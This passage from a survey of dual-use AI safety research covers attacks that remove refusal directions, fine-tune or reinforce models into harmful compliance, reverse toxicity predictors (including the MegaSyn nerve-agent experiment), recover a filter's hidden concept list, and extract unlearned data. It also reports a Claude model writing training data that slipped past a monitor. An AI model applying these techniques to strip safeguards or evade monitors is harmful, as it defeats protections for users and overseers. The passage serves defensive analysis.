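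Other defences distort the attacker's calculation. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds decoy signals to a model's weights without retraining it, so that the difference between the averages points the wrong way. Young reports that such decoys cut the success of an automated attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 88.7% to 18%.

INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, instead tries to leave the attacker nothing useful to measure. It fine-tunes the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. The quantity it reduces is

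d = (difference between the average components along r)² / (sum of the two variances).

In the first example, the average components are 6.4 and 1.4 and the variances are 0.64 and 0.04, so d is about 37. As d approaches zero, removing r does little to make a harmful request look harmless. Training the model only to reduce d could destroy its refusals, so the training also rewards it for refusing whatever it refused before and for answering harmless requests as usual. The model then has to rely on something other than r to refuse.

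The researchers compared INSEP with six earlier defences on eight models. On Qwen2.5-7B, standard removal of the refusal direction gave a harm score of 0.80 out of 1 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP. An automated search for the best edit raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.17. On a combined measure of safety, sensible answers and general knowledge, INSEP averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the best earlier defence and 0.47 for no defence.

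Several earlier defences did worse than no defence on some models. Adversarial training against the removal of the refusal direction, for example, had cut attack success from 53% to 10% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in its original evaluation, but in the new comparison it did worse than no defence on five of the eight models. Other defences had low harm scores because they had damaged the model. A 1-billion-parameter Llama with one of these defences scored 0.003 for harm but refused 86% of harmless requests.

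INSEP's lead is probably real but somewhat inflated by the test. One of the five attacks does not change the weights, and only INSEP had trained against it. The requests the attackers used to estimate the refusal direction also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning or an attacker who searches for a new direction in the defended model.

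There is less evidence that training can spread refusal over many directions. Young cites a study of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model in which more varied openings for refusals increased the number of directions involved and made removing any one of them less effective. This might explain why the newer OLMo model is resistant, though Young did not measure it. But in a 7-billion-parameter model, adversarial safety training left refusal concentrated in a few directions and only moved it to an earlier stage of processing. Another method trains the model to give longer refusals, which spreads refusal over more of the reply. The edit then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models, but the tests used only the standard estimate of the direction.

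### Three routes to harmful compliance

A defence that protects the refusal direction may do nothing against other ways of removing refusals. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three methods of removing refusals on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: removing the refusal direction, fine-tuning on harmful answers, and reinforcement learning with a harm judge (the method used in *HarmRLVR*). All three produced models that scored close to the maximum for harmful compliance, but the models differed considerably in other respects, as the table shows.

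| Measure | Model | Original | Direction removed | Harmful fine-tuning | Harmful reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems solved | Qwen | 83.8% | 84.7% | 74.6% | 83.7% |
| | Llama | 76.9% | 77.0% | 2.4% | 77.5% |
| Harmful requests that got a valid harmful answer | Qwen | 19.8% | 53.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| | Llama | 21.8% | 60.0% | 30.9% | 66.4% |
| Questions about nonexistent things answered as if real | Qwen | 60.8% | 75.5% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
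| | Llama | 16.0% | 12.5% | 98.3% | 97.0% |

Fine-tuning did the most damage, which made the Llama model less useful to an attacker. Removing the refusal direction barely reduced mathematical ability and did not make Llama more likely to invent facts. Reinforcement learning also preserved mathematical ability, but it made the models go along with anything, including questions about things that don't exist and requests for actions they could not carry out.

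Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to judge whether harmful requests broke safety rules. Models attacked with reinforcement learning judged the requests about as well as the original models did, and then carried them out. Fine-tuned models largely lost the ability to judge them. With the refusal direction removed, Llama still judged the requests well, but Qwen did so less well. This fits the evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

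An instruction to think about safety before answering restored some caution. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, it lowered the scores of the models attacked with reinforcement learning from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. Among the fine-tuned models, Qwen's score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1, but Llama's fell from 4.9 to 2.5. Kabir and Tiganj describe the effect on fine-tuned models as negligible, which is true only of Qwen.

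The attacks also differed in how easily the researchers could undo them. Putting the original refusal direction back into the activations largely repaired the models that had lost it, partly repaired those attacked with reinforcement learning, and did almost nothing for the fine-tuned ones. This could help someone restore a model they have received, but it won't deter attackers, who have no reason to repair the model. The results suggest that defences built around the refusal direction will be weakest against fine-tuning, which produces harmful behaviour that no longer depends on that direction.

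The comparison is limited because the researchers trained each model only once. They also had to fine-tune for longer to reach the same compliance as the other methods, which probably increased the damage.

### Whether to publish a refusal direction

Publishing a model's refusal direction gives attackers almost no extra help. If the model is open-weight, anyone can recompute the direction from two averages, and if the weights are private, outsiders have no model to apply it to.

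A finished tool or an edited model saves an attacker more work. Shi and colleagues withheld their software, the directions they fitted and the requests they used, reasoning that a general tool would work on many other models. They acknowledge that the technical details in their paper still make the attack easier to reproduce. The edited version of GLM-5.3-Flash was already public.

Young published most of the edited models in the comparison, arguing that similar ones were already available. That argument did not apply to OLMo-2-32B, because Young had found no public version of it without refusals. Young released the edited versions of OLMo-2-32B under a weak kind of gated access, using a form that records who applicants are and approves all of them automatically. By Young's account, the form does not limit who can obtain the models.

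However, removing a refusal direction adds little to a model's skill. In one study that Young cites, it raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47% but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The analysis has a stronger case for publication than most artifacts in this field because the defences depend on it. Training against simulated removal, planting decoys and measuring the overlap in INSEP all begin with the same subtraction of averages. Publishing results about defences also carries some risk. Brugere and colleagues accept that their list of failed defences could help an attacker choose a target, but argue that keeping it secret would leave developers relying on protection that does not work. They released neither the defended nor the attacked models.

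A refusal direction is harder to retarget than preference data. A censor could compute a direction from questions about a banned subject, but the results of Joad and colleagues suggest that adding it would make the model refuse almost everything. The censor would need a way to add it only when the subject came up. Dang and Ngo note that existing conditional methods use a separate detector to decide when to steer.

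## Harm classifiers and toxicity predictors

A developer can use a harm classifier as the detector that conditional steering needs, or as a filter that blocks everything scoring above a chosen threshold. Someone looking for harmful material can run the same classifier and keep what the filter would block.

### Filters as search tools

Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 1,000 harmful ones. A filter catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it flags 900 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones. About one flagged document in 12 is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in the whole collection. In general,

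odds after flagging = odds before × (share of harmful flagged / share of harmless flagged),

which here is (1/999) × (0.90/0.01), or about 0.09.

A searcher can tolerate missing many more harmful documents than a developer can. If the classifier gives graded scores, the searcher can therefore raise the threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold catches half of the harmful documents but flags only one harmless document in 10,000. The searcher then gets 500 harmful documents and about 100 harmless ones. The classifier would fail as a filter at this threshold, but it works very well for search. If it gave only yes-or-no verdicts at the lower threshold, the searcher would have to sort through all 10,890 flagged documents.

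Researchers have long used classifiers to find both high-scoring and low-scoring text. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) scored a large collection of web pages with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google hosts. They kept the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents, and trained a language model further on them. For sentiment, they trained one model on the most positive 2% and another on the most negative 2%. Given neutral openings, the original GPT-2 model wrote positive continuations 50% of the time, compared with 77% for the model trained on positive text and 33% for the one trained on negative text.

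More specialised filters could work the same way, including the one used in Deep Ignorance, a project that removed material on dangerous biology from a model's training data. This kind of search saves reading time but finds only what the collection already contains, whereas a classifier that guides a generator can lead to material nobody has written down.

### The MegaSyn experiment

The best-known sign reversal took place at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina. Its MegaSyn software proposes new molecules and uses predictive models to score them. In simplified form, the usual score is

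score = predicted useful activity − predicted toxicity.

In August 2021 Sean Ekins, the chief executive, was preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on technologies relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The organisers wanted to hear how AI for drug discovery could be misused, and Ekins asked a colleague, Fabio Urbina, for an example. They changed the minus sign to a plus, so that the software rewarded toxicity as well as activity. *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024) describes the change as switching a single setting from 0 to 1.

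The team also steered the search toward molecules resembling a well-known nerve agent. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold. They included that nerve agent and several other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of them. Many of the other molecules were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than the known agents. Urbina says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the run was no different from the company's ordinary work.

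The researchers did not narrow down the list, assess whether anyone could make the molecules, or make any themselves. They withheld the technical details from publication but showed them to the reviewers.

### What the molecules prove

The experiment shows that reversing a toxicity predictor takes almost no effort. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the new molecules were, because their toxicity was only predicted. The molecules also lay well outside the range of the predictor's training data, so the predictor was extrapolating.

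Selecting the highest scores makes this problem worse. Suppose that true toxicity and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_t² and σ_e². For a molecule whose predicted toxicity is d above the average, the expected true value is

d · σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²)

above the average. If the two variances are equal, a molecule that seems to be 4 units above the average is really only 2 units above it, on average. The new molecules that scored higher than known agents are the ones most likely to owe their position to error.

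The known agents in the output are some evidence that the predictor is accurate, since they are toxic and the software generated them even though they weren't in its training data. But the team had directed the search toward molecules like one of these agents, which makes the rediscovery less surprising.

It is also unclear how much the reversed toxicity predictor contributed, because the team did not report a search without it. A search using only the activity model and resemblance to the nerve agent might have found many of the same molecules. The activity model was an ordinary drug-discovery tool, which the company had already used to look for medicines that act on the same part of the body's chemistry as the nerve agent.

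Outside experts disagreed about the practical danger. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly turned out not to be a reliable guide to what would work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. Both can be right, because finding candidates faster helps only someone who can also make and handle them.

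According to a slide in Ekins's 2024 talk, all the compounds fall under the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The new molecules therefore had new structures but belonged to a family that governments already control.

There seems to be no published follow-up that tests the predictions, and a responsible one would be hard to design. In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, released a working group's report, *Artificial Intelligence*. Slides from OPCW (2026) list the group's topics, including the prediction, synthesis and production of chemicals and signs of misuse. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentator's newsletter, describes the report's main message as optimistic about AI's value for verification, and criticizes safety tests of advanced AI for mostly overlooking chemical weapons.

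Searching for toxic molecules can also help protect people. A University of Alberta team set out to predict novel toxic compounds for a reference library that would help the OPCW identify unknown agents, according to *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025).

### Steering text toward or away from toxicity

Several early methods for making language models less toxic used a classifier to guide the choice of each word, and all of them could be reversed to increase toxicity. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) uses the gradient of a toxicity classifier, the direction in which a small change to the model's activations would raise the toxicity score fastest. Moving the activations in the opposite direction cut the rate of toxic text from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts designed to provoke racism. Moving them along the gradient would make the text more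 toxic, a risk the paper acknowledges.

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, made guidance much cheaper. They trained a small language model on two classes of text, one desired and one undesired, and used it to guide a larger model:

P(token) ∝ P_large(token) · P(desired class | text so far, token)^ω,

where ω sets the strength. Exchanging the names of the two classes reverses the guidance. A model with 345 million parameters could steer one with 1.5 billion, more than 30 times as fast as the gradient method.

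DExperts uses two small models, an expert trained on acceptable text and an anti-expert trained on toxic text:

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) · (P_expert(token) / P_anti(token))^α.

A positive α steers the text toward the expert, and a negative α steers it toward the anti-expert. In the sentiment tests, GPT-2's continuations of neutral openings were positive 94% of the time with α = 3.2 and 4% of the time with α = −3.2. Fluency fell by about the same amount in both directions. The effect was less symmetrical when the opening already had a strong tone. Steering made 64% of continuations negative after positive openings, but only 36% positive after negative ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that it is easier to turn a positive text negative than the reverse.

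If the base model also serves as the expert, the formula becomes P_base^(1+α) / P_anti^α. This is the formula for emulated disalignment, Zhou and colleagues' attack, with the aligned model as the anti-expert. The attack has the same form as an older method for detoxifying text.

An attacker may not need to reverse anything, because the anti-expert already generates toxic text. DExperts shared its anti-expert, a GPT-2 model trained on hostile internet comments, and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reused it in a replication. However, this anti-expert adds little to what anyone can do with a current open model.

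Even in 2022, people could generate toxic text without a classifier. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic, as training data for better classifiers. For 14,174 of the statements, a classifier's score guided the generation toward higher or lower toxicity. GPT-3 wrote the other 95% from example sentences alone. An attacker producing ordinary hate speech therefore gains little from a classifier. Defenders did benefit from the data, since retraining existing classifiers on it improved their performance by 7–19% on three sets of human-written text.

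Better classifiers might shift this balance. Most current guard models, the language models that developers use as harm classifiers, learn only to output a verdict. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, argue that such models rely on shortcuts, for example treating any mention of credit card details as dangerous. Text that maximised such a score might be full of alarming phrases and of no use to a criminal. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, has to account for every word. Its score is

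s(x) = log P(x | unsafe) − log P(x | safe),

so it asks whether the text looks more like unsafe or safe writing. The gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy averaged 0.09, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3Guard, a leading verdict model. The researchers also used it to rewrite unsafe prompts as safe ones, which worked 61% of the time. In principle, exchanging the two labels would point the rewriting the other way. A guard that models unsafe text well is both a better filter and a better guide for someone who reverses it.

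### Recovering a hidden list of blocked concepts

Some filters contain a list of forbidden concepts that their developers would rather not reveal. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, came with a filter that turns each generated image into a vector and compares it with 17 stored vectors, each representing a forbidden concept. If the image is too similar to any of them, the filter blacks it out. The developers published the vectors but not the words they encode.

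In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) converted a long list of candidate words into vectors and looked for matches with the filter's 17 blocked concepts. They recovered 15 exactly and came very close on the other two. Storing entries as vectors protects them only if they are hard to guess, and blocked concepts usually come from ordinary vocabulary. A filter whose entries came from any catalogue an attacker could obtain would have the same weakness.

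This read-out showed that every concept on the list concerned sex or nudity, and that the filter ignored violence. That knowledge was not dangerous, since anyone who wanted violent images could have discovered it by trying, and people building applications on Stable Diffusion needed it. The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept that reason but argue that open documentation would do more good, because a filter's security should not depend on secrecy.

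Secrecy also makes it hard to hold a filter's developers to account. The Stable Diffusion filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts to create a harmless picture of Donald Trump at a swimming pool, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden. They attribute the difference to an accidental association in the vectors. Users who cannot see what a filter checks for cannot easily tell such an accident from a political decision.

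### From safety filter to censorship

A censor can retarget a classifier by changing the labels and training it again, sometimes with little data. In the DExperts tests, about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough to reduce toxicity to roughly the level that GeDi achieved. The method does not require toxic comments, so a censor could use comments critical of a government instead.

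Ball and Hackemann examine this possibility throughout the process of building a chatbot. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. The table summarises their comparison.

| Stage | What a censor needs | Computing cost | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Control of the original training | Very high | Fundamental, because the model never learns the material |
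| Preference training | The model's weights | Moderate to high | Persistent, but further training can undo it |
| Controls while the model runs | Access to the running system | Negligible to moderate | Superficial and easy to change |

Their evidence covers all three stages. Press reports describe Chinese companies removing problematic material from training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. Several studies found that Western models also give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, apparently because the available text in that language already reflects state control.

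China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists also saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which suggests a filter on its output. As an example from outside China, Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk's changes to Grok, some of which also led it to praise Hitler. Musk apparently made the changes through Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation.

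These cases show that people use the same kinds of methods for censorship as for safety, but not that published safety work made the censorship possible. Keyword lists are much older than chatbots, and anyone who runs a chatbot can write a system prompt. Classifiers that recognise a viewpoint however someone phrases it are a stronger concern, because keyword lists cannot do this. Ball and Hackemann argue that every improvement in a classifier's accuracy also improves this kind of censorship. That seems right in principle, but they do not compare censors who use safety researchers' models with censors who build their own.

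Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that governments have other means. China, for example, can keep Western models out. But a ban deprives a country of all of a model's uses, whereas a filter can remove a single subject. They also consider the objection that courts and laws prevent such abuse in democracies. They reply that this requires a strong rule of law and the ability to check foreign models, and that American free-speech law might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

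Ball and Hackemann reject the view that alignment research should stop, because unaligned models also endanger people, and they cite reported suicides among users. Others might want it stopped because they think adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that jailbreaks protect freedom much as VPNs help people evade internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann instead recommend independent tests for suppressed information, competition between developers, and more openness from researchers about misuse. The tests seem the most useful of these against a secret filter, since outsiders can run them without the developer's cooperation.

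### Hosted and published classifiers

A developer can either keep a classifier on its own server and answer queries, or publish the weights. The choice affects what an attacker can do and what everyone else can check.

| | Hosted classifier | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking many candidates | Possible within the provider's limits, and the provider can keep records | Unlimited and private |
| Following the gradient | Not directly possible | Possible |
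| Retargeting | Requires training a copy on the classifier's answers | Possible by retraining |
| Response to misuse | The provider can block users or change the classifier | The developer cannot recall copies |
| Outside inspection | Inputs and outputs only | The whole model |

Hosting alone provides only modest protection. In the DExperts study, a hosted classifier scored an entire web collection of about 7.5 million documents, a size inferred from 2% of it being 150,000. Hiding most of a model's output probabilities may not help much either. OpenAI's service revealed only GPT-3's 100 most likely tokens at each step, yet DExperts still cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 52% to 11%. This partly answers the question Zhou and colleagues left open about restricted probabilities, although DExperts steered GPT-3 toward safer text.

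Attackers can also use a published classifier to test ways of evading it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model with access to a monitor eventually wrote training data that passed the monitor and still made a small model misaligned. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a new guard model, acknowledges the same risk and recommends human oversight, records and a way to appeal wrong decisions. A provider that hosts its classifier can limit such testing by restricting queries and watching for unusual patterns.

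Open classifiers let small developers protect users without building a filter from scratch. Lek and colleagues note that researchers also use guard models to score simulated attacks and to measure how often chatbots refuse, and developers can train red-team generators on the models' scores. Open release also lets outsiders inspect the classifiers. Rando and colleagues found the gap in the Stable Diffusion filter because its code and vectors were public.

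For ordinary toxic text, these benefits probably outweigh the risk, since language models can already write such text and readers can recognise it without a score. Toxicity predictors for molecules are a harder case, because few people can judge a molecule by looking at it. Ekins told Scientific American that a hosted service could limit who uses a drug-design system, how many molecules each user generates and how toxic they may be. Ouagrham-Gormley considered such regulation premature without evidence that the technology makes weapons easier to develop. Hosting would also offer little protection where others can rebuild the predictor, and Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran its experiment with public data.

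## Unlearning and data filtering

A harm classifier works outside the model, so someone who downloads open weights can run the model without it. Developers who want a more lasting safeguard try to keep dangerous or private knowledge out of the model itself. They can suppress the knowledge after training (unlearning) or remove documents containing it from the training data so that the model never learns it (data filtering).

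### Learning with the sign reversed

A language model learns a text x by lowering its loss, L(x) = −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the text. Each training step moves the weights θ a short way down the slope of the loss. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, moves them up the slope:

learning: θ ← θ − η·∇L(x)

unlearning: θ ← θ + η·∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the slope and η is the step size. This kind of unlearning is itself a sign reversal that the developer makes on purpose.

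The loss has no maximum, however. It is 4.6 when the model assigns the text a probability of 1% and 13.8 when the probability is one in a million, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. Gradient ascent therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, which damages the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation makes the push fade. It treats each text in the forget set as the rejected reply in a preference pair that has no chosen reply. Dropping the chosen reply from the loss used in direct preference optimisation leaves

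log(1 + ρ), with ρ = (p(x)/p_ref(x))^β,

where p_ref is the model before unlearning. The strength of the push is proportional to ρ/(1 + ρ). With β = 1, this is 0.5 at the start and about 0.01 once the text has become a hundred times less likely. Other variants listed in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on recovering unlearned text, also train the model on a retain set, meaning data it should still know, or add a KL penalty on that data.

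### Why suppressed knowledge returns

To see how unlearned facts can come back, suppose a model answers two-option questions, and its log-odds of answering question i correctly are g·sᵢ. Here sᵢ measures how strongly the weights store fact i, and g is a gate shared by all the facts on one subject.

| Model | g | sᵢ | Correct answers | Correct on other questions after retraining on a few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
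| Original | 1 | 3 | 95% | – |
| Unlearned | 0 | 3 | 50% | 95% |
| Filtered | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Before retraining, the unlearned and filtered models both guess. Retraining changes each number in proportion to its effect on the log-odds, which is sᵢ for the gate and g for the stored fact. In the unlearned model, g starts at 0, so the first steps move only the gate. Once g is back at 1, the model recovers every fact, including those missing from the retraining data. In the filtered model, retraining raises sᵢ only for the questions it covers. Opening the gate further doesn't help with the other questions, because their sᵢ is still 0.

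Real unlearned models behave much like the gated one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. It quotes a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in place.

Retraining on data unrelated to the suppressed subject can also undo the suppression. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made the method ineffective.

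Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked directly for information that remained after unlearning. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of unlearned Llama models and could still distinguish texts in the forget set from other texts, for all the major unlearning methods they tried. This is weaker than recovering the texts, because the classifier needs labelled examples and gives only a yes or no. But models that retained more of this information were more vulnerable to known reconstruction attacks. Goel and colleagues turn the measurement into a risk score for deciding when a model should decline a sensitive input. An outsider might use the same score to find out whether a particular person had asked for their data to be deleted.

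### Comparing a model before and after

Exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model without the unwanted data, avoids the problem of a closed gate. Many researchers consider it the gold standard. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found that it can still help an attacker who has kept the earlier model. They treat the earlier model as a mixture of the later model and the removed data, and solve for the removed data:

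log q = log p_after + w·(log p_before − log p_after), with w > 1.

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token, and q estimates its probability in the removed text. Zhou and colleagues used a formula of the same form to reverse a pair of base and aligned models.

Suppose both models continue a medical record that begins with a patient's name. The earlier model gives "a cold" a probability of 40% and "asthma" 20%, while the later model gives them 45% and 2%. The earlier model alone would write "a cold". But "asthma" became ten times less likely when the developer removed the record, so even a modest w makes "asthma" the top choice.

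Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 7B, on small datasets. They then fine-tuned fresh copies on the same data with a tenth left out. The attacker knew the first half of each passage, or the question in each question-answer pair, and had to complete the rest word for word. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Removed text | Model | Later model alone | Earlier model alone | Both models |
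|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (MUSE) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| | Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors' biographies (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| | Llama-2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Harmless biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| | Llama-2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

An attacker with both models could use the earlier one alone, so the marginal uplift is the difference between the last two columns. On the news articles, this was 12.3 percentage points for Phi-1.5 and 5.4 for Llama-2. The gain shrank as the earlier model memorised more of the text, because it could recite more on its own. With simulated patient records, exact recovery rose from 14% to 21%.

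Defences helped little. Adding unrelated data, up to ten times the amount the developer had removed, lowered recovery only slightly. Adding enough random noise during training removed most of the attacker's gain, but it left the model hardly better at its task than one that had never been fine-tuned.

*TRACE*, from October 2026, describes an attack that works without access to any of the removed text. The attack mainly targets approximate unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. These methods adjust a finished model using only a small amount of text, so the pattern of changes in the weights reveals which words the removed text contained. The attack assembles sentences from those words and keeps those to which the original model assigns a much higher probability than the unlearned model does.

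In tests that removed eight texts at a time, the attack recovered between 61% and 96% of them exactly, depending on the model, dataset and unlearning method. The same search using only the earlier model's probabilities never recovered more than 48%. When the developer removed 128 texts at once from Llama-2 7B, the attack still recovered 71–74% of them exactly. An attacker who could see output probabilities but not weights recovered 55% of the texts from a small model, compared with 76% with access to the weights.

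Retraining without the data gave much better protection against this attack. In one comparison, exact recovery was 5% after retraining and 51% after negative preference optimisation. Exact unlearning leaks most to someone who already knows part of the text.

These percentages probably overstate the danger for a typical large model. Both studies fine-tuned models for several passes over small datasets, which encourages memorisation, whereas pretraining may use a document only once. Both attacks also need the earlier model or its saved output probabilities. Anyone who downloaded an open model could have these, as could staff who keep old versions in case an update fails and customers who recorded a service's probabilities. A developer who unlearns data after an open release leaves the old copies in circulation and gives their owners a newer model to compare them with. Unlearning the data before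 the first release avoids this.

The attacks are also more relevant to private data than to dangerous knowledge. Neither study tried to recover hazardous text. Someone who wants hazardous information and already has the earlier model can question or fine-tune it directly. Comparing the earlier model with the unlearned one helps more when the attacker doesn't know what to ask for, as with the contents of a stranger's medical record.

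### Models that never learned the material

Filtering the training data avoids the need to hide knowledge in a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* is a large test of this approach by researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some models they first removed documents related to dangerous biology. A keyword search flagged documents that might be related, and in one version a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the final phase of training. The stricter filter removed 8–9% of the documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

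O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common sense.

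They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on biology documents. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not teach them any of the missing material.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

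O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is less reassuring if the attacker is a novice, who might need a model to explain the text. The weakness can be useful when a model runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

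The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this worked badly. Although the models learned the real material slightly more slowly, their scores on the questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the biological-sounding text helped the models guess the answers.

### How much the resistance proves

Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle, since the attack took less than a day, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, because WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. If they are right, the safety of a filtered model depends partly on how hard the removed documents are to find.

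*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) challenges the interpretation of the experiment. It argues that how hard a model is to retrain depends on how its outputs respond to changes in its weights, and that two models can differ in this for reasons unrelated to what they know. In the example with the gate, writing g as h/1000 would leave every answer unchanged, but plain gradient descent on h would reopen the gate a million times more slowly, even though the model still contained all the facts.

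The paper reports that a similar change in how the weights are expressed can, with little compute, give the unfiltered model the same apparent tamper resistance as the filtered one. It concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance after accounting for this effect. The number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. The filtered models still scored at chance before any attack, and this result does not show that an attacker can restore their knowledge with little compute.

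Filtering and sign-reversed learning can also work together. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) pretrained models on filtered data, interleaved with steps of gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. The October objection may apply here too, because gradient ascent could make medical text harder to learn without reducing the model's knowledge of it.

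It is unclear how these results extend to the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

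### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering is much less effective against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data and then gave the models ordinary safety training. Some of these models were more vulnerable to certain attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked one group of the models, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

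They explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge, such as how a laboratory technique works, is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model that has not seen them cannot easily reconstruct it. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way and requires no particular facts. A model can learn how to be insulting from novels, arguments and jokes, and it can agree to a dangerous request without knowing how to carry it out.

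The earlier studies suggested that models sometimes need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to propensities but not to knowledge. Their explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them, and the studies used different models, data and tests. A stronger test would filter both kinds of material from the same training data.

If the distinction is right, filtering and refusal training protect against different things. A model that had never learned dangerous biology would still lack the relevant facts if its refusals were removed, even though it would then comply with requests for them. Filtering out toxic text, however, would not remove the need for refusals.

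### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a harder case because it depends on general programming skill as well as specific knowledge. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rose steadily as this training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material mixed into general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning.

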